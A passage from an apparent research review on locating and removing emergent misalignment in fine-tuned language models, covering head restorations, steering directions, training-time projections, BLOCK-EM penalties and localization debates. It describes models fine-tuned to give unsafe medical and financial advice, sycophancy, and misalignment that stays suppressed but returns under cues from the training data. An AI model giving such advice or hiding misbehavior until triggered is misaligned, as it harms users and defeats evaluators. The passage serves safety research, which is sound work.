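The repaired model based a child's dose on body weight and refused to recommend a double dose of an antibiotic after a missed one. A gap as large as 3 versus 27 safe answers would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million trials, while 27 and 30 are not statistically distinguishable. Unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1, so the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 0.97 in this sample. One unsafe answer in 36 also meets the 5% cut-off used earlier as an example, so the 17 heads are a removal set, although the true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 14%.

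The post reports less evidence for its controls. Restoring 17 random units improved the multiple-choice score by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the chosen heads, but the post gives no written answers for random units. Restoring the chosen heads also raised the science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for random units, so part of the medical gain may come from a general shift towards correct answers.

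A science check can also miss side effects. The experimenter used a similar search to reduce sycophancy in an ordinary chat model. The three highest-scoring units passed the science check, but disabling them cut agreeableness from 99% to between 51% and 82%. With the final set of 12 units, sycophancy fell only from 97% to 78%.

In Llama, the first search found only five units, and restoring them barely changed the answers. The limit on the science score had been tuned on Qwen and was too strict for Llama. After the experimenter loosened it, the search found 14 units, and restoring them raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for Llama's base model. The repair therefore also works in a second architecture, though less completely.

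### What the adapter had changed

The units that the adapter changed most were not the ones that mattered most. The rank correlation between how much a unit changed and how much it mattered was −0.167, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The experimenter takes this as a sign that fine-tuning built no new mechanism.

Inheritance could produce the same result, because a head's output can change a lot when only earlier layers have changed. The post describes the adapters as rank-1 additions to the MLP's output matrix. If that is right, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models and differ only in their inputs. The search also could not have directly undone the trained change. Restoring a slice replaces its neurons' activations, but the fine-tuned model then multiplies them by its own output matrix, which is what training changed.

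That description may be inaccurate, since ranking heads by weight change makes little sense if training did not change any heads. Either way, the first step discarded 808 units using a measure that turned out to be a poor indicator of importance, so some of them may be better than the units it kept.

### One direction, removed and injected

The experimenter ran the same medical prompts through both models and subtracted the base model's average activations from the fine-tune's to get a single direction. They removed this direction from the fine-tune and, separately, added it to the base model at layer 15. The added vector was half the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. The experimenter chose this strength because it gave the largest gap in multiple-choice score between adding this direction and adding a random one.

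| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tune, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The injection eliminated the base model's preference for the safe option on the multiple-choice questions, lowering its margin from +25.1 to −0.2, while the random direction lowered it only to +19.9. But only two of the 15 written answers were unsafe, one more than with the random direction.

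### How little 15 questions can establish

Fisher's exact test measures how likely such differences are to arise by chance. The base model gave 15 answers with the injection and 15 without, and 23 of the 30 were safe. If these 30 answers were split at random into two groups of 15, the safe answers would be divided at least as unevenly as 14 and 9 about 8% of the time.

| Comparison | Answers out of 15 | p (two-sided) |
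|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune before and after removal, safe | 1 and 6 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tune before and after removal, unsafe | 12 and 5 | 0.03 |
| Base model before and after injection, safe | 14 and 9 | 0.08 |
| Random direction and real direction, safe | 12 and 9 | 0.43 |
| Base model before and after injection, unsafe | 0 and 2 | 0.48 |
| Random direction and real direction, unsafe | 1 and 2 | 1.00 |
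| Fine-tune and base model with injection, unsafe | 12 and 2 | 0.0007 |

Removal and injection each changed the number of safe answers by five, so the interaction contrast for safe answers is zero. The asymmetry appears only in the unsafe answers, where removal eliminated seven and injection added two. That difference of five answers is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

These tests treat the answers as independent. A paired test would be more suitable because every condition used the same questions, but it needs the results for each question. Even in the most favorable case, where the injection made five safe answers unsafe and improved none, a paired test gives p = 0.06.

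The injection produced two unsafe answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 40%. It would have needed five to differ from the base model at the usual 5% significance level, and seven to differ from the random direction. If the true rate were 20%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference from the base model only about one time in six. The only firm result, in the last row of the table, is that the injection fell far short of reproducing the fine-tune.

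More questions would help, since detecting a difference between 60% and 80% safe answers four times out of five takes about 80 questions per condition. The experimenter calls the work exploratory and trusts the sign of each effect more than its size. For the injection, though, the comparison with a random direction is too weak to establish even the sign.

### Seventeen heads one way, one direction the other

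| | 17 heads | One direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base values into the fine-tune, or direction removed | Safe answers rose from 3 to 27 of 36 | Safe answers rose from 3 to 10 of 36 |
| Fine-tuned values into the base model, or direction added | Not reported | Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 of 15 |

The claim that repair is easier than installation is based on comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one. Those cells differ both in whether the test was repair or installation and in what the experimenter swapped. The single direction also worked poorly for repair, so its poor result in installation is unsurprising.

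The missing experiment is to copy the fine-tuned outputs of the same 17 heads into the base model and have the judge rate the answers. The experimenter says the conclusion would change if this installed the bad advice. The five-head study by Haseeb and Tahir has a similar gap, because it scored its transplant only by movement along a direction.

If the copied outputs of the 17 heads did install the bad advice, most of the puzzle would be resolved, and the failure of the injection would be specific to that one direction. If they didn't, the wrong strength could not be the reason, since the copied outputs have the same strength as in the fine-tune. Distinguishing between the explanations below would then require further experiments.

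### Was the safe behavior only outvoted?

The experimenter's explanation is that LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so the fine-tuned model never lost its safe behavior and the adapter merely overrode it. Restoring a few heads makes the model produce the safe answer again. Installing the bad behavior is harder because there is no small set of components to add.

Besides the low rank correlation, the experimenter cites two observations. The two models had the same most probable token 83% of the time on questions unrelated to medicine. A crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary of features from both models, had no feature specific to the fine-tuned model.

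The prompting result is stronger evidence than either of these observations that the safe behavior survived. Three safe examples in the prompt raised the fine-tune's safe answers from 3 to 23 of 36 without using the base model's activations, so the fine-tune must still be able to answer most of these questions safely. Examples of the same length and style that give no safety advice would be a useful control, given how much answer length mattered in the experiments by Rao and colleagues.

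The 17-head repair is weaker evidence that the safe behavior was intact, because the base model's outputs may have supplied the safe content. Replacing the 17 heads' outputs with an average over unrelated text would test this. If the heads only override a safe answer that the rest of the network still produces, this replacement should work almost as well as restoring the base model's outputs. In a similar test, Haseeb and Tahir set their chosen heads' outputs to zero in three misaligned fine-tunes. The preference margin for the bad answer fell by 0.066 to 0.148, compared with at most 0.017 for random heads. This is consistent with the heads overriding a safe answer, but the result comes from fixed answers to ten prompts.

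If the adapter really is a rank-1 addition to the MLP's output matrix, it consists of just two vectors per adapted layer. Adding it to the base model would reproduce the fine-tune exactly, which makes it harder to accept the claim that there is nothing compact to add. A single fixed direction lacks the adapter's learned rule for when to change the activations and by how much.

Full fine-tuning freezes no weights, so it partly tests the role of frozen weights. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction at the most effective layers lowered misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the misalignment direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers somewhat less coherent. Loos and Eberle also removed most of the misalignment from fully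 fine-tuned models by restoring the prompt cache.

Repair also works better than installation in this full fine-tune. When Drake and Eberstadt added the medical direction to the pretrained model, which has had no instruction tuning, misalignment rose only modestly and clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest strength. Frozen weights therefore aren't needed for partial repair, or for repair to work better than installation. This is unsurprising because a fully fine-tuned matrix, like a LoRA-tuned one, equals the original matrix plus a change.

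The explanation could still hold in a weaker form, in which safe behavior persists through either kind of training. The test is also incomplete, because it used one direction in a much larger model and left about half of the misalignment. Running the four-step search on a model fully fine-tuned on the same medical data would show whether a small set of heads can repair that model too.

### A threshold or a conjunction

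A vote is a sum with a threshold, so the outvoting account, like the example of fifty equal contributors with a threshold of 34, predicts that repair will work and installation will fail. The same results could also come from a conjunction, in which the 17 heads produce bad advice only together with particular MLP outputs or other heads, much as misalignment in Loos and Eberle's Qwen models needed the last prompt token.

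If a transplant of the 17 heads failed, one could add further groups of fine-tuned components to it to test why. If the misbehavior appears once the components' total contribution passes a threshold, any group that contributes enough should produce it, and the interaction contrast should be near zero in log-odds. If the misbehavior requires the heads and another component together, only groups that contain that component should produce it, and the contrast should be positive.

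Drake and Eberstadt split the weight change from their medical full fine-tune into independent parts and kept only the largest ones. As they kept more parts, misalignment rose gradually and leveled off near the full fine-tune's rate. This looks more like the parts' effects adding up than like a few parts all being required together. However, misalignment might jump suddenly at a different threshold for each question, and averaging over questions would hide those jumps. Scoring each question separately would show whether this happens.

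### The wrong dose or the wrong direction

The experimenter judged written answers for only one injection, at one layer and one strength, and did not compare that strength with what fine-tuning itself produces. The injection may have been too strong, since even injecting the random direction reduced the number of safe answers by two.

Soligo and colleagues searched more widely, trying every layer and a range of strengths, and their medical direction from *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* did install misalignment. They also built their direction from misaligned and aligned answers rather than from the fine-tune and its base model.

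The choice of direction can matter even at equal strength. Drake and Eberstadt injected two directions into the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. A persona vector built in that model made 11.5% of answers misaligned, while a direction taken from an insecure-code fine-tune produced no misaligned answers in 800. Yet removing the persona vector from the medical fine-tune did not reduce its misalignment. The direction that worked for removal came from the fine-tune itself.

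A single activation direction may also not be enough to induce the misbehavior, as in the single-layer experiments of *Emergent misalignment on a budget* described earlier. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* instead adds a direction in weight space, obtained from two fine-tunes with opposite behavior. This induced misalignment, and weight changes like this often generalized further than activation steering before they damaged general abilities.

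To test this explanation, one could inject both kinds of direction at several multiples of the natural dose and judge the written answers. If some dose produces coherent bad advice and a random direction of equal size does not, the original injection failed because of its dose or direction. If no dose produces coherent bad advice, a single fixed direction is probably not enough.

### A misleading metric

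A margin between two fixed answers can change without a matching change in the written answers. In this study, comparing the repairs by margin also gave the wrong order. The margin was slightly higher with the instruction to be safe (+12.7) than with the three safe examples (+11.7), although the examples produced more than twice as many safe answers.

This explains why the injection looked successful, but not why it failed to change most of the written answers. One could test how well the margin predicts written answers by plotting it against the rate of unsafe ones for many interventions, including partial restorations of the fine-tune. If models with a margin near zero usually write unsafe answers, the injected model is an exception that needs its own explanation. If they usually write safe answers, the score of −0.2 was not evidence that the injection had installed the misbehavior.

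### A search that selected only for removal

The four-step search looked for a removal set, keeping a unit only if restoring it helped the fine-tuned model give safe answers. The experimenter ran no corresponding search for an installing set, so these experiments could have missed a small one.

A reverse search would start with every fine-tuned component installed in the base model, including the adapter's own output. It would return components to their base values one at a time for as long as the bad advice persisted, and repeat this in several random orders. It should consider all the units, not just the 200 that the adapter changed most, and use written answers to confirm the final set.

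If the search ended with about 17 heads, the apparent asymmetry would have come from searching in only one direction. If every run ended with hundreds of components, installation would require more components than repair. If the installing set shared no head with the 17, the usual overlap between installing and removal sets would be absent here, either because some fine-tuned components suppress the bad advice or because the copied outputs carry changes from earlier layers.

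## Needed to learn the misbehavior or needed to express it

The restorations described so far change a fine-tuned model after training, so they test whether the model needs a component to *express* the misbehavior. To test whether the model needs the component to *learn* the misbehavior, a researcher can block the component during training, unblock it afterwards, and check whether the model misbehaves. The two tests can give different results. A model might learn a behavior through one component and later express it through several, or it might need a component to express a behavior that it could have learned without that component.

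### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

Nadaf ran both tests on the same part of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a *subspace* of the residual stream (a few directions and all their combinations). To find it, Nadaf had the model answer questions about medicine, finance, sports and code, then fed each answer back to it under two system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the residual stream over the answer came from the prompt. At each of layers 18, 24 and 30 (of 48), the subspace is built from up to four directions that capture most of this difference.

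Four directions are a tiny part of the stream's 5,120 dimensions, so random subspaces of that size would overlap by only about 0.0008, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. The subspaces from the four topics overlapped by 0.51 on average. Nadaf saved the directions before fine-tuning any model, so they can't be a by-product of the fine-tuning.

To block the subspace, Nadaf replaced the stream h at every token with

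h_new = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the subspace's directions. This *projection* sets the stream's component along each of them to zero, and training signals can't pass back through them either. For the training-time test, the projection ran at all three layers throughout LoRA fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and Nadaf switched it off before testing the model. For the inference-time test, it ran only while a published, already misaligned fine-tune wrote its answers. In a third experiment, Nadaf added the leading direction at each of the three layers to the original model.

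| Condition | Misaligned answers | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 27.7% | |
| Subspace blocked throughout training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Published fine-tune | 27.9% | |
| Published fine-tune, subspace blocked while answering | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Original model, persona direction added | up to 45.4% | 0.0% |

Blocking the subspace during training prevented all the misalignment the test could detect in 2,100 answers from three training runs. Blocking it after training removed about 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17–52%). The lower bound on the probability of necessity is therefore 1 for learning the misbehavior and 0.36 for expressing it.

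The inference-time projection may be too weak, as noted earlier. But when Nadaf applied it to a model made misaligned with a single steering direction, none of the model's 2,800 answers were misaligned. The projection can therefore be thorough when the misbehavior arises in only one way, although that is an easy case. The ordinary fine-tune probably produces it in other ways too.

At inference, this is the reverse of the medical case in the previous section, where repair worked and installation mostly failed. Here, adding the direction produces plenty of misalignment, but the fine-tune only partly needs the subspace. How lopsided the result looks depends on the dose:

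| Dose, as a share of a typical activation's length | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% |

Blocking the subspace in the published fine-tune lowered misalignment by 10.2 percentage points. Adding the direction had a smaller effect than blocking at a dose of 0.20 and a larger effect at 0.25, so the interaction contrast would change sign between those doses. The doses are not given as multiples of the natural dose, so we don't know which one makes the comparison fair.

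### What else the projection prevented

The blocked models didn't learn to give bad financial advice either. An ordinarily fine-tuned model gave it in 90% of answers to financial questions, and the blocked models never did. Nadaf had decided beforehand that a targeted intervention should lower that rate by no more than five percentage points.

The 0.0% could therefore mean that the model needs the subspace to extend narrow bad advice to other topics, to learn the bad advice in the first place, or even to portray a reckless character at all. A model fine-tuned on good advice kept its trained behavior under the same projection, but this is only weakly reassuring. The same alignment score measures both the narrow behavior and the broad misalignment, so any well-aligned model would have passed.

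The subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's default assistant character, so blocking it might have damaged the assistant in general. Nadaf ruled this out by removing that direction from the subspace before blocking the rest, and misalignment still stayed at 0.0%. The model uses the persona directions much more than random ones, so the random control leaves open whether blocking any heavily used directions would have the same effect. Blocking four other heavily used directions would be a stricter control.

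The projection also had to act on activations. In another experiment, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and removed the persona directions from their updates. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter, and the models still learned the bad advice. The updates may have written in other directions, which later layers converted into the persona directions. Misalignment seems to require that the residual stream can carry the persona signal during training, but not that the trained weights write it there directly.

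### Removal and suppression

An intervention that ends a misbehavior may have *removed* the machinery behind it or only *suppressed* it, leaving machinery that something else could switch back on. The misbehavior rate can be zero in both cases, so a researcher has to test how easily the behavior comes back. Nadaf designed such a test for edits to a model's weights:

1. Edit the matrices that write to the residual stream at the three layers, so that they can no longer write along the persona directions.
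2. Add the leading persona direction to the edited and unedited models at increasing doses, and measure the preference margin on 75 prompts.
3. Find the onset dose in each model. This is the smallest dose at which the margin has risen by more than 4 (in natural-log units) from its value without the addition.
4. Compare how steeply the margin rises with the dose in the two models.
5. Extract the persona directions again from the edited model, and check whether they lie in the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear.

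The onset dose was 0.15 in both models, and the margin rose about 21% more steeply in the edited one. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have taken a larger dose, or the margin should have risen more slowly. About 97% of the newly extracted signal lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Adding a random direction never reached the onset. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

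The onset dose is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was little reason for the edit to raise it. The edit changes what three layers write to the stream, but the researcher adds the persona direction by hand, and the edit leaves the later layers that respond to it unchanged. The second extraction is more informative because the model produced the persona signal itself, from a prompt, through layers that the edit hadn't touched. Both results come from an edited version of the original Qwen model, not from a misaligned fine-tune, and the doses are based on margins rather than written answers.

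In a separate experiment, Nadaf did edit misaligned fine-tunes, subtracting the persona component from the weight changes made in training. That component was only 0.3% of the change, and removing it had little effect on the misalignment. All these edits rest on the assumption that the weights write the disposition in the same directions that carry it in the activations. In the published fine-tunes, the weight changes were concentrated in different directions, which Nadaf never edited after training, so a weight edit that removes the disposition may still exist.

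A change of context can also bring a suppressed behavior back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three defenses: mixing other data into the training set, training the model further, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds to the training examples a prompt that asks for or explains the bad behavior. After each defense, models could still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from the bad training examples. Some models gave no misaligned answers on standard evaluations unless such a cue was present.

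If a restoration brings misalignment to 0% on the usual eight questions, the researcher should also try prompts that resemble the training data. Drake and Eberstadt, for example, used a form of inoculation prompting on a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on insecure code, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none in 800. The usual questions alone can't show whether the misalignment was gone or had become conditional.

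Another possible test is to train the repaired model on the bad examples again and count how many it takes for the misbehavior to return. If the repair removed the behavior, the model should need about as many examples to learn it again as it did the first time. The good and bad answers would need similar lengths to avoid the false resistance that Rao and colleagues found.

### Twenty features blocked with a penalty

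Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu developed *BLOCK-EM* to stop misalignment from spreading while still letting the model learn its narrow task. They deliberately chose a difficult test, in which the narrow task was itself to give bad advice. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice, then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 (of 32) to choose which features to block. Their search resembled the one that Wang and colleagues ran on GPT-4o. They considered features whose activity had fallen as well as those whose activity had risen, and looked for ones that could both make the base model misbehave and make the fine-tuned model behave better. They kept the 20 with the strongest effects.

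They then trained the base model again with a penalty added to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature's activity had risen in the misaligned fine-tune, the penalty is the square of any increase above the base model's level on the same text. If it had fallen, the penalty is the square of any decrease below that level. A change in the opposite direction is not penalized.

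Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of test questions were misaligned. The share fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher value. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models followed their narrow training only 4% less often. Unlike the models in Nadaf's experiment, these models could learn the bad advice without much of the broad misalignment.

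The effect of the penalty depended on which features it covered and how many. Penalizing 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 whose activity had changed most reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features, but penalizing only the three added between the tenth and the thirteenth had little effect, so the features seem to be redundant.

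### The return of misalignment

Those results come from one *epoch*, a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. At λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model hadn't reactivated the blocked features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return.

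| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The features no longer mean the same thing | Check how well the autoencoder reconstructs layer 20 | Reconstruction stayed good |
| Layers after 20 learned to get around the block | Freeze layers 21–32 during training | Misalignment still returned |
| Layers up to 20 found other directions | Search the new model for features that control misalignment | The search found 20 more |

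The first test is the weakest, because an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer well even if some of its features now affect behavior differently. The freezing experiment is stronger, since it shows that the later layers didn't have to change for misalignment to return.

Patching supported the same conclusion. Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the misaligned model's residual stream at layer 20 with the base model's for each new token of the answer. They did not patch the prompt tokens, and layers 21–32 kept their fine-tuned weights. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, so the later layers were not enough on their own to produce it. Because the patch replaced the whole stream at that layer, it can't show which directions carried the signal.

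The new features help fill that gap. They averaged 14 points, compared with 24 for the original 20, on a score that adds how much misalignment a feature can cause and how much it can remove. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the longer training with 100 features drawn from the searches on both models. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20, most likely because training had found other routes through the same layer.

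Longer training can also matter even when nothing is blocked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that emergent misalignment tends to appear late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, though only 2 of the 12 open models tested showed it consistently. A block that only slows learning could therefore seem to prevent misalignment if training stops early. The blocked and unblocked models should train for the same number of steps, well past the point where the unblocked one becomes misaligned.

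Nadaf's projection, by contrast, still worked after two epochs. Only 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% in an unblocked model trained for as long. Several things could explain the difference from *BLOCK-EM*. The projection removes all signal in the blocked directions, whereas the penalty only discourages unwanted changes. The projection also acts at three layers, and it stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which might otherwise have led it to become misaligned in another way. The two studies used different models and training settings, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

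### Concept ablation and steering away

Helena Casademunt and colleagues had already projected directions out during training in 2025, when they introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning*. The method finds directions associated with an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, but not when the finished model is used. According to Drake and Eberstadt, one version reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The directions came from a misaligned fine-tune, so anyone using this method has to produce the misbehavior once before preventing it.

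Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version, removing one persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. In three training runs, 0.8–2.0% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1–10.0% when they removed a random direction instead. In the run for which they give details, the model wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the random control. The persona direction seems to have been necessary for much of the broad misalignment but not for most of the narrow skill. This result is cleaner than the 0.0% in Nadaf's study, even though some misalignment remained.

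A different intervention on a persona direction had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from its persona direction. This raised average misalignment across three training runs from 24% to 50%, with 51% in the first run. Steering along random directions gave 15–19%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 19% to 28%, while steering along random directions lowered it to 12%.

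Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. Suppose that the bad advice is easiest to fit when the stream extends 6 units along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 4 units at every step, training has to make the weights add 10. When the steering stops, the stream extends 10 units instead of 6, so the model is more misaligned than if it had been trained without steering. Training can't compensate for a projection in this way, because the projection sets the component along that direction to zero whatever the weights add.

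Steering away is therefore not a stronger version of blocking, and its failure doesn't show that the direction is unnecessary. If anything, the rise in misalignment suggests that training was using the direction. The finished medical fine-tune of the 32-billion-parameter model also depended on its own direction for about half of its misalignment. Projecting out that direction during medical training would test whether the model could have learned the behavior without it, but Drake and Eberstadt don't report this experiment.

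They also tested whether steering *towards* the persona direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code would install misalignment. It had no measurable effect, as 0.50% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned with or without the steering. But by the same reasoning, steering towards a direction reduces how much training pushes the weights to learn it. Other researchers have used exactly this method to *prevent* a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the direction is insufficient for learning.

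### Redundancy in training and in the finished model

An inference-time test can reveal substitutes that already exist in the finished model, such as the backup heads discussed earlier, while a training-time test can reveal substitutes that can form during training. These are different kinds of redundancy, so a component may prove necessary in both tests, in only one, or in neither.

| Component blocked throughout training | Component removed afterwards | Likely reading |
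|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior doesn't form | Misbehavior ends | Training found no substitute, and the finished model has none |
| Misbehavior doesn't form | Much of it remains | The finished model has other routes, but training didn't build them without the component |
| Misbehavior forms anyway | Misbehavior ends | The finished model depends on the component, but training can replace it |
| Misbehavior forms anyway | Much of it remains | The component is irrelevant, or redundant at both stages |

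The persona subspace belongs in the second row. A model could have other routes to misalignment and still be unable to learn them without that subspace. The models trained with it blocked didn't learn the bad advice either, so they may never have started on the changes that create those routes.

A component can also move to a different row as training continues. After one epoch, the features in *BLOCK-EM* looked necessary for most of the misalignment. After two epochs at a moderate penalty, the model had become misaligned without them. A single experiment can therefore show only that a particular method, on particular data, didn't produce the misbehavior without a component within a given number of steps, not that training cannot produce it.

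The reverse inference also fails. Even if removing a component from a finished model ends the misbehavior, the model might still have learned to misbehave without that component. Removing it after training leaves the rest of the network unchanged, whereas blocking it during training gives the optimizer thousands of steps to build a replacement.

In the model where misalignment returned, the penalty had kept the original 20 features from moving in the harmful direction, so restoring them to their base-model values would probably have changed little. In an ordinary fine-tune on the same financial advice, steering against these features reduced misalignment. The same features can therefore be important to misalignment in one fine-tune and almost irrelevant in another, even when both use the same training examples.

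## What each result permits one to say about location

Anyone who makes a claim such as "the misalignment is in layer 20" has to specify which fine-tune they mean, because two fine-tunes can depend on different components. They also have to define "in", because researchers use the word in at least four ways, which can refer to different parts of the same network.

### Four meanings of "where"

| Meaning | How to find it | Why it can differ from the others |
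|---|---|---|
| Where training changed the weights | Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones | A large change may have little effect on behavior |
| Where a probe can read the behavior | Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the behavior from activations | Later layers may not use what the probe reads |
| Where an intervention changes the behavior | Patch or steer one component at a time | The component may only pass on a signal |
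| Where an edit best removes the behavior | Edit many places and compare the results | An edit can override something stored elsewhere |

For example, in the search that led to the 17-head repair, the units that training had changed most were not the ones that helped most when restored.

Probes and edits can disagree too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make the chat model Alpaca-7B more truthful. Following an earlier method, they chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads where a probe best separated true answers from false ones. Steering at those heads worked much better than steering at 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

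They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. For five of these, editing the single head was about as effective as editing all the heads, and none of the five had stood out in the probe's results. Wang and Veitch suspect that the first comparison favored the chosen heads because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probe.

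This warning applies to steering and to experiments that train one layer at a time. It applies less to transplants, because a transplant can use only the values that the fine-tuned model already has, while training can find whatever values make a head produce a behavior.

### The permitted inferences

The table covers a set of components S, tested in both directions with the same scoring rule. As before, f is monotone if giving more components their fine-tuned values never ends the misbehavior.

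| Result | What follows | What does not follow | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration works | The fine-tune needs S to misbehave. If f is monotone, every installing set contains part of S | S stores the misbehavior, or is enough to produce it | Transplant S |
| Restoration fails | The fine-tune can misbehave without S | S is irrelevant | Restore S together with possible substitutes |
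| Transplant works | S is enough in the base model. If f is monotone, every removal set contains part of S | The fine-tune relies on S | Restore S |
| Transplant fails | S is not enough by itself | S contributes nothing | Transplant a larger set that includes S |
| Both work | S is needed in the fine-tune and enough in the base model | Training changed S, or every member of S matters | Swap the weights of S, then try smaller sets |
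| Restoration works, transplant fails | The misbehavior needs S and something else | The parts form an AND gate (they may simply add up) | Measure the interaction contrast in log-odds |
| Transplant works, restoration fails | S is enough, and so is the rest | S was active in the fine-tune | Restore S while holding possible substitutes at their usual outputs |
| Both fail | The rest is enough without S, and S is not enough without the rest | No member of S matters | Restore S together with parts of the rest |

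If a restoration only lowers the rate of bad answers, the entries apply to the share of bad answers that it removed.

The statements about every installing set and every removal set hold exactly for weight swaps but can fail for activation patches. Neither kind of restoration shows that S stores the misbehavior. S may pass on a signal from earlier layers, or its contribution may be needed to keep a total above a threshold.

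*Path patching* can test whether a component relays a signal. It sends the patched output to only one chosen later component, while everything else receives the original output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using it to distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only strengthens or weakens a signal that also travels directly.

All the entries also apply only to the prompts tested. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in small image networks by the ordinary method, then allowed slight changes to the images. Only 10–47% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, were certain to keep matching the full network.

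### The case for a compact switch

Some researchers think of an acquired misbehavior as a compact switch. In their view, the base model can already play a reckless or malicious character, and fine-tuning turns that character on. This would explain why training on one narrow topic affects answers on every topic, and why a few hundred benign examples can undo the misbehavior.

Several results support the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what the model already has. The persona features existed before fine-tuning, and a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix is enough to teach the misbehavior. A direction taken from one fine-tune can reduce misalignment in another. Three heads were largely interchangeable between fine-tunes on medicine, finance and sports, which would be surprising if each fine-tune had built its own machinery. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*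 (2025) cites other studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing abilities.

However, most of this evidence comes from restorations, from steering at high strength, or from fine-tunes that could change only one matrix. A switch should pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency at the strength that fine-tuning gives it. None of the misalignment studies described so far reports a few heads or a single direction that passes both tests in an ordinary fine-tune.

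### The case for a distributed shift

A rival view is that fine-tuning makes many small changes to existing mechanisms, and the model misbehaves once enough of them add up. As Drake and Eberstadt kept more of a fine-tune's weight change, misalignment rose gradually. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of a fine-tune's misbehavior, and restoring a few components usually did not remove all of it. This view also predicts that misbehavior will be easier to remove than to install whenever many changes are needed to produce it, as in the example of fifty equal contributors.

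The idea that the changes are spread evenly is harder to reconcile with the restorations in which five chosen heads did far better than random heads from the same layers. If it were true, the choice of heads would hardly matter.

Both views could be right about the same model. In Sun and colleagues' study of instruction following, thousands of early neurons seemed to create a signal that far fewer heads then collected. If a misbehavior had this structure, the weight changes from training would be widely distributed, but an intervention could block the misbehavior at a small set of activations.

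To compare the views, a researcher could transplant larger and larger sets of components, adding them in several random orders. If there is a switch, the misbehavior should appear when the same component is added in every order. If the shift is distributed, the misbehavior should appear at roughly the same set size, whichever components are included.

### Localization and editing

Other researchers doubt that asking for a location is useful at all, partly because of attempts to edit facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to its subject ("Paris", say), restored the original activations at a few layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited one layer at a time to make the model output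 a false answer instead.

Knowing where a fact seemed to be located barely helped predict how well edits would work. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between localization results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the localization results raised this only to 94.8%.

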